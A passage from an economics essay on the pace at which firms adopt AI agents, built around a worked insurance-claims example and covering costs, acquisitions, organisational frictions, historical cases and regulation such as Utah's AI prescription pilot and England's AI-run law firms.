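where r is the interest rate and λ is the rate at which the fixed cost falls. Suppose the fixed cost is $500,000 and halves every year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The right-hand side is then about $372,000. The average claims firm saves $1.95 million a year, so it should adopt immediately. The firm with five clerks should wait almost two years, until the fixed cost has fallen to about $131,000.

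Under this rule, the firm should adopt only when it can recover the fixed cost within 1/(r + λ) years, which is about 16 months here. If the fixed cost fell by 90 percent a year, the limit would be five months. Rapid progress can therefore make small firms postpone adoption, even though it lets them afford the agent sooner.

The prospect of a better model is a weaker reason to wait. If the insurer can replace the model and keep the connections, instructions and test cases, it loses little by starting with the current one. It should wait only if the next agent would make much of that work useless.

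Uncertainty about errors can also justify waiting. Suppose a firm with 20 clerks thinks there is an even chance that the agent will save $6.50 a case and an even chance that it will make too many mistakes to be usable. The fixed cost is $500,000, and the firm looks three years ahead. Adopting now has an expected gain of $85,000. If the firm waits a year to learn from others' experience, its expected gain is $140,000, because it avoids spending $500,000 on an agent that doesn't work. For the average firm, the savings lost by waiting would exceed the value of the information gained.

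A cheap trial may be better than waiting. If a three-month trial costs $50,000 and settles the question, the expected gain for the 20-clerk firm rises to about $236,000.

Managers may also worry about short-term profits. Yu and colleagues found a "J-curve" in profit margins. Firms in the early stages of adopting AI had lower margins than firms that hadn't adopted it, while firms with deeply integrated AI had higher margins. They don't claim that AI caused the difference, but they note that firms often need time to adapt their management to a new technology. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit might leave the decision to a successor.

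### Pressure from rivals

A firm can safely wait only while its competitors don't use the agent to take its customers. How much they can undercut it depends on what it sells. If an insurer pays out $650 on the average routine claim, a saving of $6.50 per claim is only 1 percent of the payout, and passing it on to customers would hardly lower premiums. Svanberg and colleagues argue similarly that vision tasks are too small a part of most firms' costs to give an adopter a large advantage.

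The pressure is much stronger on contractors that handle claims for insurers. Suppose a contractor charges $22.50 a claim and pays its clerks $20 of that, half for the routine check and half for the rest of the work. Using the agent reduces the contractor's cost to $13.50 a claim. If a rival adopts the agent and lowers its price to $17.50, a contractor that matches the price without using the agent loses $2.50 on every claim.

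Lower prices may drive small firms out of business rather than make them adopt the agent. At a price of $17.50, a contractor with five clerks would earn $4 a claim with the agent, or $60,000 a year. It would take more than eight years to recover a fixed cost of $500,000, so its owner would do better to close or sell. The agent's share of the industry's cases would still rise as customers moved to larger contractors. If the fixed cost were $50,000, the small contractor could recover it in ten months and stay in business.

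New firms can build their procedures around the agent from the start and have no clerks to lay off. But they have to win customers, which takes time. David describes a model in which no existing firm switches, but firms with lower costs reinvest their profits and outgrow the rest. The share of output from the new method then follows a logistic curve, with κ equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' growth. If AI-based contractors grow by 30 percent a year while the others shrink by 10 percent,

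κ = ln(1.3/0.9) ≈ 0.37

and the 10–90 time is about 12 years. Even if the new contractors doubled in size every year while the others stayed the same, it would take more than six years. New entrants could therefore change an industry within months only by frightening existing firms into adopting, or by buying them.

### Buying firms to automate them

Investors have put billions of dollars into buying service firms and automating their work. According to Mrkšić (2025), who runs the AI company PolyAI, they usually buy firms such as call centres and accountants for about one year's revenue. These firms typically have profit margins of 10 to 15 percent before interest, tax and depreciation, and the investors expect AI to raise those margins. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* adds that the buyers want to keep the customers while replacing the work behind the service.

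The claims contractor shows why buying a firm and introducing the agent might be profitable. The contractor handles 300,000 claims at $22.50 each and earns $750,000 on revenue of $6.75 million, an 11 percent margin. A buyer who paid one year's revenue for it would need nine years to recover the purchase price. With the agent, profit rises to $2.7 million, and the buyer recovers both the purchase price and the agent's $500,000 fixed cost in less than three years. If competition then lowers the price to $17.50 a claim, profit falls to $1.2 million and the buyer needs about six years.

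Several recent deals follow this plan:

- Wheatley (2026), in *AGI raises $70M to buy up and transform insurance firms*, reported on a company that raised the money in July 2026 to buy insurance firms and rebuild their operations around AI.
- Beacon raised $225 million to buy small software companies and was acquiring about one a week, according to Dina (2026), in *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*.
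- Thrive Holdings buys accounting and IT firms and places its own AI engineers inside them. In August 2026 it raised $2 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $12 billion (Dina, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*).
- Long Lake agreed in May 2026 to buy the business-travel company Amex GBT for about $6.3 billion, 60 percent above its market price, as reported in Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026).

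Long Lake was founded only in 2023, according to Travel Weekly's *Long Lake Management to acquire American Express GBT for $6.3 billion*. These sums show what investors expect, but they aren't evidence that the automation works. Long Lake, for example, will make money from the deal only if it improves Amex GBT enough to justify the 60 percent premium.

The investors' estimates of how much they can automate are also uncertain. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, examined 70 kinds of service business and concluded that AI could automate 30 to 70 percent of the work in ten of them, according to Capital and Clarity's *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*. General Catalyst backs both Beacon and Long Lake, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Mrkšić, who sells AI to service firms, argues that the most successful of these firms use it to help their staff rather than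 replace them.

At Beacon's pace of one firm a week, a single buyer would need almost ten years to acquire 500 claims contractors, but less than four to acquire the largest 200, which handle more than half the cases in the size distribution used above. Several buyers could work at once. Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* names four major venture firms that expanded such investments in 2025, in fields including insurance.

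Money might not be the main limit on spreading the agent by buying firms. At one year's revenue each, 500 average contractors would cost about $3.4 billion, roughly half the price of Amex GBT. The buyer still has to negotiate each purchase and then install the agent, but as the new owner it can order a change that the previous managers might have put off for years.

### Cheaper clerks and better tools

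If agents replace many clerks at once, the remaining clerks may have to accept lower pay, which would make replacing them less worthwhile. Suppose the cost of a clerk's time falls from $30 an hour to $24. The human cost of a routine case drops to $8 and the cost of review to 80 cents, so the saving falls from $6.50 to $4.70 and the break-even size rises by 38 percent. If the fixed cost is halving every year, that delays adoption by nearly six months. The saving disappears only if the cost of a clerk's time falls to $8.33 an hour.

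Better tools for clerks could have a larger effect. Hall cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that an old technology often improves when a new one competes with it, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. If an AI assistant helped clerks do the routine check in 10 minutes instead of 20, the cost of having a clerk do it would fall to $5. Switching to the agent would then save only $1.50 a case, before counting the cost of the assistant. A firm could therefore gain most of the benefit of AI without automating the task.

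### When the supplier raises its price

In the claims example, an insurer pays $0.50 for tokens on each case but would break even at $7. A supplier without competitors could therefore charge far more than its costs. Brookings notes that the 88 percent estimate for shared vision systems holds only if suppliers keep their prices competitive. It warns that the high cost of developing AI could lead to natural monopolies, markets in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several.

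With a fixed cost of $500,000 and the firm sizes used above, a monopolist whose costs were 50 cents a case would earn the most by charging about $5.50. The break-even size would rise from 13 clerks to 56, and the share of firms that adopt would fall from 96 to 57 percent. But the agent would still handle about 86 percent of the cases, because the largest firms would keep using it. High prices would mainly delay adoption by small firms, and the monopolist could get many of them to adopt by offering them a discount.

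Competition between AI developers makes such a price unlikely for the model itself, but a claims-system vendor that shuts out rival agents might be able to charge it.

Even the possibility of a price increase can discourage adoption. An average firm that expects the price to rise to $5.50 a case soon after it installs the agent would expect to save $1.50 a case instead of $6.50, and would need 13 months instead of three to recover the $500,000. A firm with 20 clerks would need more than five years, so it might refuse to adopt without a long contract at a fixed price.

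A supplier that earns money on every case also has a reason to help firms get started. Hall notes that technology producers often offer free training and low introductory prices. AI developers have also begun to invest in installation. In August 2026, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that a joint venture between Anthropic and financial firms including Blackstone had made its first acquisition, a month after its launch. The venture aims to get more businesses using Claude. A claims supplier that makes a profit of $2 a case would earn $600,000 a year from an average firm, so it could pay the entire $500,000 set-up cost and recover it in ten months. It would earn only $30,000 a year from a firm with five clerks, so it would need a much cheaper way to connect that firm.

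## Fitting an agent into a working organisation

Even when a supplier pays the whole set-up cost, the insurer's own lawyers, managers and clerks have to do part of the work. Delays in that work can be expensive. For example, an agent that saves $6.50 a case would save a large claims firm with 1,000 clerks and 3 million routine cases a year $19.5 million annually. Each month between buying the agent and using it fully would therefore cost the firm about $1.6 million in lost savings. A four-month delay would cost about $6.5 million, more than a $5 million installation.

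During that time the firm has to approve the agent, give it access to data and accounts, connect it to old software, write down unwritten rules, run a trial and change people's jobs. The agent can do some of this work itself, and other insurers can reuse some of it.

### Approval and access

The firm's lawyers and security staff will want to know where the supplier stores customers' medical and bank details and whether it trains models on them. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT report on more than twenty companies, describes similar worries after the release of ChatGPT, when executives feared that confidential data typed in by an employee could turn up in an answer to a competitor. Many companies told staff not to use ChatGPT on the company network, blocked it for a while and set up task forces to write rules. Three years later, companies were still struggling to get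 beyond pilot projects.

Much of the delay in approving an agent is waiting. A security review might take 40 hours of work but three months to finish, because the same few people review every product the firm buys. The agent can fill in the security questionnaire and summarise the contract in minutes, but people still have to approve it. The next insurer can reuse the supplier's answers, though its lawyers will probably want to read the contract.

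Once the lawyers agree, the agent needs accounts. A clerk's login may open any claim in the firm, which is a tolerable risk because one person can read only so many files in a day. Many copies of an agent with the same login could quickly read all 3 million, so a fault or a break-in could expose far more. The firm therefore has to decide what the agent may read, change and pay in each system. The agent can draft a list of permissions from the records that clerks open for routine claims, and another insurer can start from the same list. At every firm, the people responsible for each system still have to grant access.

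### Old software and unwritten rules

To settle a routine insurance claim, the agent might have to use six systems, for policies, claim files, repair estimates, fraud checks, payments and email. Some may be decades old and have no API. Programmers can build a connection to such a system, or the agent can operate its screens as a clerk does, which is quicker to set up but may fail when someone changes a screen.

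Asplund, in *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, also interviewed a manager whose agents became much less reliable when they worked across more than four or five systems. Independent connection faults would cause a more gradual decline, so the sharp drop suggests another cause, such as the agent picking the wrong tool or finding conflicting records. This is one user's experience, but an insurer could guard against the problem by using ordinary software to gather each claim's records before the agent starts.

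Agents can write most of the connecting software, and insurers with the same claims system can share it. Any features that an insurer has added to its own version would still need separate work.

The office customs that Mollick emphasises are harder to transfer. An agent can find many of them by comparing past decisions with the manual. It might find that one office paid 90 percent of the claims that arrived a week late, while another refused them all. A manager then has to choose a single rule, and may be reluctant to put it in writing if the old custom favoured some customers for no good reason. Other insurers can copy the method for finding these customs, but they have to make the choices themselves.

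### From the trial to full use

The firm can start a trial by running the agent on past claims. At 50 cents each, 30,000 claims cost $15,000 in tokens, and the agent can finish them overnight. People need longer to judge the results. If the agent disagrees with the original decision on 4 percent of claims, senior clerks have 1,200 disagreements to settle, which takes 300 hours at 15 minutes each. They can't assume the original decision was right, because past decisions contain mistakes too.

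The firm would then let the agent decide some new claims and wait to see whether any are disputed. More computing power can't shorten that wait. Another insurer can reuse the test procedure and some of the sample claims, but it has to repeat the trial on its own mix of claims.

If the trial succeeds and each review takes two minutes, the firm needs 550 clerks for the work that now takes 1,000. Managers have to decide who will review decisions, who will handle disputes and what happens to everyone else. Clerks who become reviewers need training. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect white-collar staff outside software engineering to need time to learn to use the latest tools well. Reviewing may also call for different strengths. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's own hiring managers had begun to put more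 weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. An agent can write training material, but managers have to negotiate the new jobs with the people who will do them.

Finally, the firm extends the agent from the first office to all the others. Many organisations haven't got that far. Anthropic's *2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57 percent used agents for work with several stages, but only 16 percent used them for processes that spanned several teams or ran from end to end.

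Faster decisions may also just pile up at the next stage, such as the payments department. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a member of the Claude Code team says that review and security work both became slow steps once agents wrote the code.

The table gives invented times for each step, assuming the next firm has the same claims system and can reuse whatever the first firm made.

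| Step | First firm | What the agent can do | Next firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and security approval | 3 months | Paperwork | 2 months |
| Access to data and accounts | 1 month | Draft the permissions | 1 month |
| Connection to old software | 4 months | Most of it | 2 weeks |
| Unwritten rules | 2 months | Find them | 6 weeks |
| Trial | 3 months | Decide the test claims | 2 months |
| Changed roles | 3 months | Write training material | 3 months |
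| Extension to all offices | 2 months | Handle the claims | 1 month |
| Total | 18 months | | 11 months |

If agents cut the connection work from four months to one, the first firm would still need 15 months. It could save more by writing down the rules while the lawyers review the contract and by planning the new roles during the trial, which would cut the total from 18 months to 13.

The 10–90 time depends on how much firms differ in when they start and how long they take, so a long installation doesn't necessarily make it long. Suppose all 1,000 claims firms started on the same day and finished at an even rate between the fifth month and the seventeenth. Adoption would stay at zero for the first five months, but it would then take less than ten months to go from 10 to 90 percent.

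### Anthropic's interviews with its customers

For *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, three economists at Anthropic asked companies that use Claude how they had done this. They conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies, including AI start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies. They chose the companies for variety and didn't try to make the sample representative. All the companies were in the United States, and the interviews were anonymous (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026).

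At some companies, managers picked a task and ordered its automation. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes one such company, which introduced an AI tool for approving documents. Managers hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers learned to finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to take on twice the work and considered giving them gift cards. If half the reviews at the claims firm took two minutes and half took ten, output per clerk would rise to 1.5 times its old level instead of 1.8.

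Automation from above also depends on experts to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would mean building their own coffin. Close monitoring may have added to such fears. One supervisor started each day with an AI-generated report on workloads and errors, and could question an employee about a slow hour.

Elsewhere, employees started experimenting on their own. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built software to monitor filtration rates. Faisal reports that 80 percent of the roughly 100 pieces of AI-built software in the study automated tasks that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. Such projects can avoid the resistance that orders from above provoke, because the person who knows the task chooses to automate it.

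The benefits of AI often stay with the person using it. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners at the firm refused to share the method. An executive found that employees were hiding how much time they saved because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. Other AI users created work for colleagues, for example by sending the IT department seven pages of AI-written instructions. At one company, the chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts used outdated assumptions.

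The uses that companies valued most tended to involve reorganising work. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and compile a daily report for clients. An agent took over the report, and the manager spent the time discussing more important problems with clients. Some companies combined the work of product managers, designers, programmers and testers in one job, so projects passed between people less often. One law firm no longer needed junior lawyers to write certain first drafts, but worried that without this practice they would never learn to judge such drafts. So it had junior and senior lawyers revise the AI's drafts together.

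Huxiu also reports that, among uses whose benefits the interviewees described, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs. Only 7 percent directly benefited employees, nearly all by relieving them of tedious work. These are shares of the examples people gave, so they don't show how much money each kind of use brought in. Companies reported few layoffs, though many were hiring less.

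### Projects that companies dropped

Some projects failed even though the AI could do the work. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruiting dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the cost. Ready-made software cost $30 to $100 a month, while a program built in-house would need someone to maintain it. Even at a clerk's rate of $30 an hour, 40 hours of maintenance a year would cost as much as the most expensive subscription.

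An equipment manufacturer found that AI could translate its product's screens into ten languages easily and at almost no cost. It dropped the feature because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages, and the cost of serving them had not fallen in the same way.

These cases are among the more believable parts of the study, because Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate them. A few clear examples are good evidence that certain obstacles exist, but not of how common they are. Every company was already a customer, so the sample leaves out firms that rejected Claude or stopped paying for it. The study also relies on a single interview for at least 50 of the 58 companies, and a manager and a clerk at the same firm might have given very different accounts.

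It is also unclear whether reorganising made the AI more useful. Companies may have reorganised around uses that had already proved valuable, and people who had put a lot of effort into a change might rate it more highly.

The MIT report gives some independent support. Armstrong and Shah studied large employers in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers. The most mature projects had some combination of three features: they tackled a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI, combined AI with other technologies, and often needed the support and advice of experts close to the work. A claims agent could have all three if an insurer already had a backlog, used ordinary programs for fixed checks and involved its best clerks.

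Armstrong and Shah also found that projects started by staff gave workers freedom, but the benefits varied too widely to measure easily. They saw people moving from doing tasks to supervising them, as machinists did when computers began to control their tools. The supervising jobs ranged from tedious checking to skilled troubleshooting, depending largely on how employers designed them. Google helped fund the work, but the companies studied weren't drawn from one supplier's customer list. In both studies, experts' cooperation mattered a great deal, and experts may have good reasons to withhold it.

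### The football makers of Sialkot

An experiment in Pakistan shows how a small change in incentives can persuade employees to accept a new technology. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, which involved football manufacturers in Sialkot. The researchers invented a way to cut the pieces of a ball from artificial leather with less waste, and gave it to a random group of firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to profit from it, but very few were using it after 15 months.

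The researchers suspected that the problem was how firms paid their cutters. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the new method slowed them down at first. Some told the owners that the method didn't work well. The owners relied on their cutters' advice and had no easy way to check it.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the technology. At some of these firms, chosen at random, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages for showing the owner that they could use the technology. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was small compared with what the firm could gain, but owners hadn't thought to offer it, perhaps because they didn't know that their employees were misleading them.

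The large claims firm could easily afford something similar. A clerk's time costs $5,000 a month, so paying 20 expert clerks a month's bonus for writing down the rules would cost $100,000, which the agent saves in two days.

The cutters in Sialkot, however, feared a temporary fall in earnings. An offer of $5,000 won't win over a clerk who expects to lose a $60,000 job. The insurer would have to offer something more valuable, such as a guaranteed job as a reviewer, and clerks would have to believe the promise. It could also extract many of the rules from past decisions without the clerks' help, but it would still need people who know the work to judge whether the agent had understood the rules.

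### Why AT&T took decades

Delay can have causes other than employees' resistance, as the history of the American telephone company AT&T shows. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines how the company replaced the operators who connected calls by hand, who once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s. It had converted more than half of its network by 1940 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

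AT&T dominated the telephone business and could order its own exchanges to change, so it didn't have to persuade hundreds of separate firms. But it had built its whole system around operators. Callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach. With automatic switching, they needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them. AT&T also had to reorganise its telephone numbers and find new ways to record calls for billing. Both the company and the technology had to change before they worked well together.

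The cost of equipment also delayed automatic switching. Manual switching became harder as the number of subscribers grew, so automatic switching paid off first in large markets. It spread to smaller ones as the technology improved and those markets grew. Some of the delay was therefore a sensible response to costs, like the small claims firms' decision to wait for a cheaper agent.

A firm that adopts an AI agent can avoid many of the changes AT&T had to make. The agent can read the same letters, open the same files and write to customers in the same language as a clerk, so an insurer could put it in a clerk's place without asking customers to learn anything. Removing the clerk entirely would be more like AT&T's conversion, because clerks also do work that isn't in the task description. They may calm an upset caller or notice that two departments have promised different things, and the firm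 has to assign that work to someone before it can do without them.

### Firms that had already gone remote

Some firms may need less reorganisation because they already did part of it when they adopted an earlier technology. Schubert (2025), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, examined whether firms that moved to remote work during the pandemic were quicker to adopt generative AI. He measured adoption by counting how many American online job advertisements up to September 2024 mentioned generative AI skills or tools.

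A simple comparison could mislead, since firms with good technology might be quicker to adopt both remote work and generative AI. Schubert therefore looked for outside pressures that pushed firms toward remote work. Some firms had to compete for staff with employers that offered it, and some hired in places with long commutes. Schubert combined these pressures with measures of how easily each firm's jobs could be done from home. By this method, a remote share 10 percentage points higher led to at least 0.6 points more hiring for generative AI skills by 2024.

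In the explanation Schubert calls a technology ladder, firms that went remote invested in skills such as data management, which then made AI easier to introduce. In the claims example, an insurer whose clerks already work from home has probably put its files online and set up secure accounts, so it would start several steps ahead of one that still passes paper around an office.

The study also found a stronger effect at firms with weaker management skills and at those that later ordered staff back to the office, so some firms may have turned to AI because they found remote workers hard to manage. The two mechanisms could both operate at once. Firms that had previously hired for more technology skills also showed a stronger effect, as the ladder would predict.

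Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of adoption. A firm that builds its own system may advertise for many AI specialists, while one that buys a finished agent from its claims vendor may advertise for none. The data end before agents could do much of what the 2026 products can do, so they are better evidence of which firms were prepared than of how quickly those firms could install an agent now.

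### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it brings results. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this distorts measured productivity. A firm that introduces a major technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganised data. Accountants and statisticians count much of this work as a cost, although it creates something the firm will use for years. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first. Later, when the firm benefits from that earlier work, productivity growth looks too high. On a graph, the dip and later rise resemble a J.

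Suppose, for example, that the large claims firm assigns 50 extra employees to install the agent in the first year and keeps 25 of them on the project in the second. The agent handles half the routine claims in the second year and all of them in the third. Each claim it handles needs two minutes of review. The firm moves clerks to other business as soon as it no longer needs them for claims.

| Year | Staff handling claims | Staff installing the agent | Claims per employee |
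|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| First | 1,000 | 50 | 2,860 |
| Second | 775 | 25 | 3,750 |
| Third | 550 | 0 | 5,450 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent in the first year, largely because the firm doesn't count as output the connections, written rules and test cases that the 50 extra employees produce. The installation costs $4.5 million in staff time over two years, which is less than the agent saves in three months at full use.

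The same effect can show up in figures for a whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher if official statistics had counted such investments related to computer hardware and software. An economy could therefore be well into a major change before its productivity figures reflect it.

But a fall in productivity doesn't prove that gains will follow. In its first year, a firm whose agent will never work has the same costs as one whose agent will succeed. Managers can learn more from what the spending has produced. If the agent's error rate on the test claims is falling and a second office can reuse the first one's connections, the investment is probably worth something. If every office has to start again and reviewers still take ten minutes a claim, the firm may just be losing money.

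## Law, liability and dependence on one supplier

A claims firm that has finished testing an AI agent and retrained its clerks may still have to wait to use it, because the law may require a person to decide claims. How long the firm waits depends on what kind of permission the work needs.

Nobody needs a licence to summarise a repair estimate or write to a customer, so a firm can give such work to an agent whenever it likes, as long as it obeys general laws such as those on privacy and discrimination. But only certain licensed professionals may prescribe drugs or conduct a lawsuit for a client, and many US states license the adjusters who settle insurance claims. Some products, including many medical devices, need a regulator's approval before a company can sell them.

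An AI agent may need both state and federal permission. Software that renews prescriptions, for example, does work that US states reserve for doctors and other licensed prescribers, and it may also be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

The rules can also differ within one industry. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary. The law doesn't apply to motor insurance, so an agent could take over motor claims in California while only assisting with health claims.

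### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah launched a trial in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the agency that regulates a profession can together relax a state rule for one named company and one product. The agreement initially lasts at most 12 months. The office can extend it twice and can end it at any time, for any reason. Doctronic's term ran to October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision.

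The system may renew about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals directly. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, patients pay $4 per renewal, and physicians will later check a random sample of about 10 percent.

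Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to reach the second phase, but the office changed this to 250 for each group of drugs. A group with ten requests a week would take almost six months to reach 250, so renewals of popular drugs could become automatic long before those of rarer ones. Even 250 renewals without a serious mistake would be consistent with a true rate of serious mistakes of up to about 1.2 percent.

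After about three months, physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had raised a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). These results are encouraging evidence of the system's judgment, but they can't show how safe it would be without a physician checking first.

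In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. It argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was in use.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the opposing case. It cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed, and a survey in which 22 percent of Utah adults had no primary-care provider. Pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. But the memo concedes that a patient's full medical history matters most in chronic disease.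 Difficulty getting a renewal is also only one of many causes of the 125,000 deaths, so the trial could prevent only some of them.

The dispute slowed the trial and probably made it safer. After members of the medical board raised concerns about heart-rhythm drugs, the office removed one of them, flecainide, from Doctronic's list. The office now consults a working group of the board on new proposals.

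To meet the Utah Department of Commerce's targets, a second company, Legion Health, needs physicians to agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reports on a third company, Nolla Health, whose system can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. The pilot starts with 100 patients and then moves to 500.

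About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state prepared its slides. If the office finished one review a month, it would need more than three years to get through them. Regulators can become a bottleneck, just as a firm's own reviewers can.

Utah's permission also leaves federal law in place. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's approval. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene against Doctronic, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But the FDA could reverse that position more easily than a formal approval, so a company that relies on it to expand takes a risk.

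### Law firms run by software

England has permanently approved an AI service as a law firm rather than as a product. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening a claim, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The founders had spent two years building and testing the system, and authorisation took another eight months.

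Garfield takes a step only when the client approves it. The SRA was worried about invented court cases, so the system can't propose case law. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. These conditions give clients much of the protection of an ordinary law firm while the software does most of the work.

Other law firms can use Garfield under their own brands, so this one authorisation could bring the service to many firms. A competitor that wants to become a law firm still needs its own authorisation. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the SRA had also authorised LawFairy, an immigration service, by February 2026, but that no other jurisdiction had followed England's approach. Conclusive Legal, an AI-based litigation firm that describes itself as "human first", launched in November, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation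 firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

Authorisation doesn't bring customers by itself. LawFairy completed its first consumer case only in November 2026, for a Swiss national who needed a British visa (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*).

Much legal help in England needs no authorisation. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that three of the four companies the British government recently gave as examples of using AI to widen access to justice were unregulated. These three help people with divorce, employment disputes and general legal questions. Such companies can start without spending eight months seeking authorisation from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, but their clients don't get the protections that it requires of law firms.

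### Bans, contracts and moving dates

Illinois law bans the use of AI to make therapeutic decisions, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) from IDFPR, the state's licensing department. The ban applies however well an agent performs. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, and supplementary work such as keeping records, as the law firm Baker Botts explains.

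The case for the ban is that a person in a mental-health crisis may be unable to judge bad advice, and a chatbot could give the same bad advice to thousands of people. The ban hurts people who can't find or afford a therapist. A Utah company can move to lighter supervision by producing evidence. The Illinois ban applies however good the model is, unless the legislature amends the law.

Labour agreements can have a similar effect in one industry. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, closing ports from Maine to Texas. Automation was one of the main issues. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a contract in February 2025 that runs until September 30, 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, and allows semi-automated equipment only with protections for dockworkers' jobs.

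The agreement gives dockworkers time and a share of the gains from new equipment. It also reduces the ports' savings, because a crane that needs less labour saves little if the employer must keep the same number of workers. The agreement covers the whole coast, so a port can't gain an advantage over its neighbours by automating first. American insurance clerks would find it harder to win such terms, because few belong to a union and an insurer can move claims to another office far more easily than a port can move its docks.

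The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by use and lists certain uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan, and setting prices for life and health insurance. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, keep logs and allow people to oversee them. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

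The extra 16 months let suppliers sell high-risk systems without meeting those requirements, but they also delay protection for people who are wrongly turned down for a job or a loan. Checking routine car or home claims isn't on the high-risk list, but EU data-protection law already gives people a right to ask for human intervention in certain important decisions that a company makes entirely by machine. A claims firm in the EU would therefore need some clerks for appeals.

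### One approval and one suspension

If clerks need a licence, each one has to pass an examination, but a regulator could in principle approve every copy of an AI agent at once. The industry might then wait two years for permission and switch within months of getting it.

Separate approvals would spread adoption out over time. Suppose 50 equally large states each had to approve the agent, and did so at an even rate over five years. Even if every firm switched on the day its state approved it, the 10–90 time would be four years. A single national approval at the end of those five years would delay the first adopters, but the 10–90 time could be close to zero.

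A suspension can also stop every copy of an AI agent at once, whereas a regulator can withdraw the licence of one human clerk who breaks the rules while the others carry on working. In March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

An average claims firm that has cut its staff from 100 clerks to 55 since adopting the agent receives about 6,000 routine claims each working week. Without the agent, the clerks can handle only 3,300, at 40 minutes each. After four weeks without it, 10,800 claims are waiting. Once the agent returns, clearing them takes 72 hours of overtime per clerk.

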